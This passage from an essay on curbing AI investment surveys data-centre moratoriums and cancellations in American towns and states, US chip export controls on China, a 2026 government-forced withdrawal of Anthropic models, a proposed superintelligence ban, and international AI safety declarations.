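Denver's city council voted unanimously on 18 May 2026 to stop accepting plans for new data centres for a year. Denver7 reports that nearly 60 people came to comment, many of them from a neighbourhood where residents had spent about a year fighting a data centre beside their homes. According to Bhakta (2026, *Denver Passes One Year Moratorium On Data Centers*), the moratorium does not stop that data centre, which was already under construction, but it does block two more that its owner, CoreSite, had planned for the same site.

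Denver is meant to use its year-long moratorium to write rules on energy, water, noise and location. The mayor and council announced a working group of 26 residents and experts in October, almost five months into the moratorium (Booth and Lenz, 2026, *Denver names data center advisory group amid moratorium*). Brookings (2026) warns in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* that a pause achieves little unless officials use it to gather data and get companies to disclose more. Denver's pause partly resembles Winner's idea of disconnecting from a system to learn about it, but the existing data centres keep running.

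A pause in one city gives developers a reason to try the next. In November the neighbouring city of Aurora passed its own moratorium, according to Harford's *Aurora City Council passes data center moratorium through September 2027* (2026). Superior, Wisconsin, adopted one after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre just across the state line in Minnesota, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). Independence County in Arkansas has banned data centre construction until 2031, although no company had proposed building one there. Each new moratorium makes a project a little harder to move and the developer a little more likely to drop it.

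Counts of these moratoriums vary. *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026) counts more than 300, including 173 in June 2026, compared with 8 in June 2025. *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (Scripps News, 2026) also counts permanent bans. Many of these places might never have attracted a data centre anyway, so the number of cancelled projects is a better measure.

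Developers cancelled at least $260 billion worth of American data center projects in the first nine months of 2026 after sustained local opposition, about half of it between July and September, according to Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). This is the best count of cancellations, and it draws on a survey of officials, regulatory filings and local media. The true total is probably higher, because only about 60% of projects disclose their cost. About half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were cancelled.

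Other counts are lower or measure something else. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) cites the research firm Relae, which found only 16 stopped projects in the third quarter, worth $64 billion. Local governments formally refused seven of them and banned four through zoning, and developers withdrew the other five. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, also counts delayed projects. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) lists at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion. For the second quarter, it counted 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Adding these figures to Heatmap's total would count some projects twice, since a developer may delay a project and then cancel it. None of the totals shows how many cancelled projects reappeared in another town.

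Heatmap compares its $260 billion with the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies will spend this year. This comparison makes the opposition look more powerful than it is, because companies would have spent the $260 billion over several years and some of the projects might have failed anyway. For example, when Ohio made developers pay for the power they reserved, more than half of the requests disappeared.

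Construction as a whole has hardly slowed. In July 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul paused environmental permits for larger data centres, which the research firm SemiAnalysis says has delayed nearly one gigawatt. Davis and Olson cite a SemiAnalysis forecast that American developers may add more than 50 gigawatts in 2027, nearly half of it already at an advanced stage. The forecast may be too high, since running that much capacity at full power would use most of the extra electricity that the IEA expects data centres to need worldwide by 2030. But even a third of it would be far more than the amount delayed in New York.

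States can do more than towns because they control permits and power lines over a much larger area. New York was the first to impose a statewide moratorium on the largest data centres, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), and Maine came within one vote in its House of passing a complete ban. Texas stopped connecting new data centres to its grid until officials had finished an audit. Pennsylvania instead set conditions for a state permit, requiring developers to pay for their own energy infrastructure, meet environmental standards and get the local government's consent.

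Critics think the moratoriums are a mistake. City Journal's *The Techlash is Silly. We Still Have to Address It* points out that data centres use only about 0.04% of America's fresh water, and recommends loosening the rules on power generation instead. But a data centre could still strain the water supply of a town with a small reservoir. The article also concedes that the effect on jobs appears negligible once construction is over, so a town that refuses a data centre mainly gives up tax revenue, some of which it has often already offered to waive.

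Delays can cost developers a lot of money. In New Mexico, local opposition, permits and a shortage of power have held up a $165 billion project, and Oracle has moved to protect itself from the expense. Delays helped lead to the cancellation of many American reactors in the 1970s because utilities had to pay interest on half-built plants. Data-centre companies are less exposed because they can install their chips elsewhere, as long as other places are willing to accept them.

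### Keeping chips from China

The American government has restrained the buildup of AI capital in China far more than any town has restrained it in America. Its export controls of October 2022 stopped Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China and covered the machines that make such chips. The Netherlands and Japan, whose companies supply some of those machines, later added their own controls. Nvidia designed slower chips for Chinese customers, and the American government banned those a year later. It blocked an even weaker chip, the H20, in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. That December, President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200 if the government received 25% of the revenue.

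Chinese developers kept building models under the controls. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on about 2,000 of Nvidia's slower chips, and released R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI had previewed a comparable system. But the controls limited how much Chinese developers could build. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's supply shows that the shortage of memory is still severe. Some of the computing has moved abroad, where Chinese companies rent the chips they can't buy.

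The controls also gave Huawei customers who would have preferred Nvidia's chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that, in December 2026, DeepSeek said Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of its models. Answering users' questions with a finished model is easier than training a new one, so this doesn't mean Huawei has caught up. Beijing was also subsidising its chip industry long before the controls, so the controls probably sped up a substitute that China already wanted. This is roughly what Drago would predict, though he was hoping for a safer technology.

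Britain's experience suggests that such a lead will eventually disappear, but perhaps more slowly this time. Slater could build a spinning machine with the help of local craftsmen. The machines that print the most advanced chips contain more than 100,000 parts, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had a prototype that had not yet produced a working chip.

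Nvidia's losses included a $4.5 billion charge in one quarter of 2025 for H20 chips and parts it could not sell. The U.S. export restrictions mainly changed who owns AI capital, and probably did little to reduce the worldwide total. Factories were already struggling to make enough advanced chips, so other customers could take most of what China did not get.

### Taking models off the market

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, an American company, to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A June executive order had called only for a voluntary framework, in which companies would give officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly denied creating a licence. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's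 New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the government has in practice created a licensing system.

One government department could do this alone because Anthropic's customers use its models on computers that the company or its partners control. If Anthropic had published the models for anyone to download, the order would have come too late, as it did with PGP. In Roland's terms, officials intervened at the second decision, about use. Anthropic still had the models and could develop new ones.

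Anthropic lost nineteen days of sales of its best products, and its customers had to use older models or go to a competitor. Investors do not seem to have minded much. TrendForce raised its forecast of capital spending between May and October, and Anthropic sold its shares to the public in November. The government had not tried to limit investment, so this episode does not show whether it could. A longer or less predictable halt might well have affected investment, since people pay for data centres in the hope of selling their output.

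It is also hard to judge whether the halt made anyone safer. In early November the administration was still refusing to explain how the framework works, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

### Bans and declarations

The most far-reaching proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would pause the development of advanced AI and outlaw both AI far more capable than people and systems with certain "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that the list of traits would cover systems already in use. Congress has not passed the bill. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

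Congress clearly has the legal power to do this, and a pause would remove a main reason for building the largest data centres. It would cost shareholders a lot of money and could hurt the wider economy, which has come to depend on the spending. The work might also continue abroad. A company can't move a half-built campus from Texas to Abu Dhabi, but it can install its next order of chips there, and its researchers can follow. Washington could make that harder with the export controls it already has, at least while the best chips are American designs. A levy on spending like the one in the two-firm game would be less drastic, but it could also lead companies to move work abroad.

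International efforts have so far been much more modest. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but nothing in the call limits how much a company can spend. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the call contains no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

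Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing the risks of AI, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Guterres can convene governments but can't compel them, so a framework with any force would need the support of the United States and China.

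In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union, despite their rivalry, worked out most of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty between them because neither wanted more countries, particularly West Germany, to have the bomb. The treaty committed them only to negotiate in good faith about their own weapons, and the Soviet stockpile kept growing for almost two more decades.
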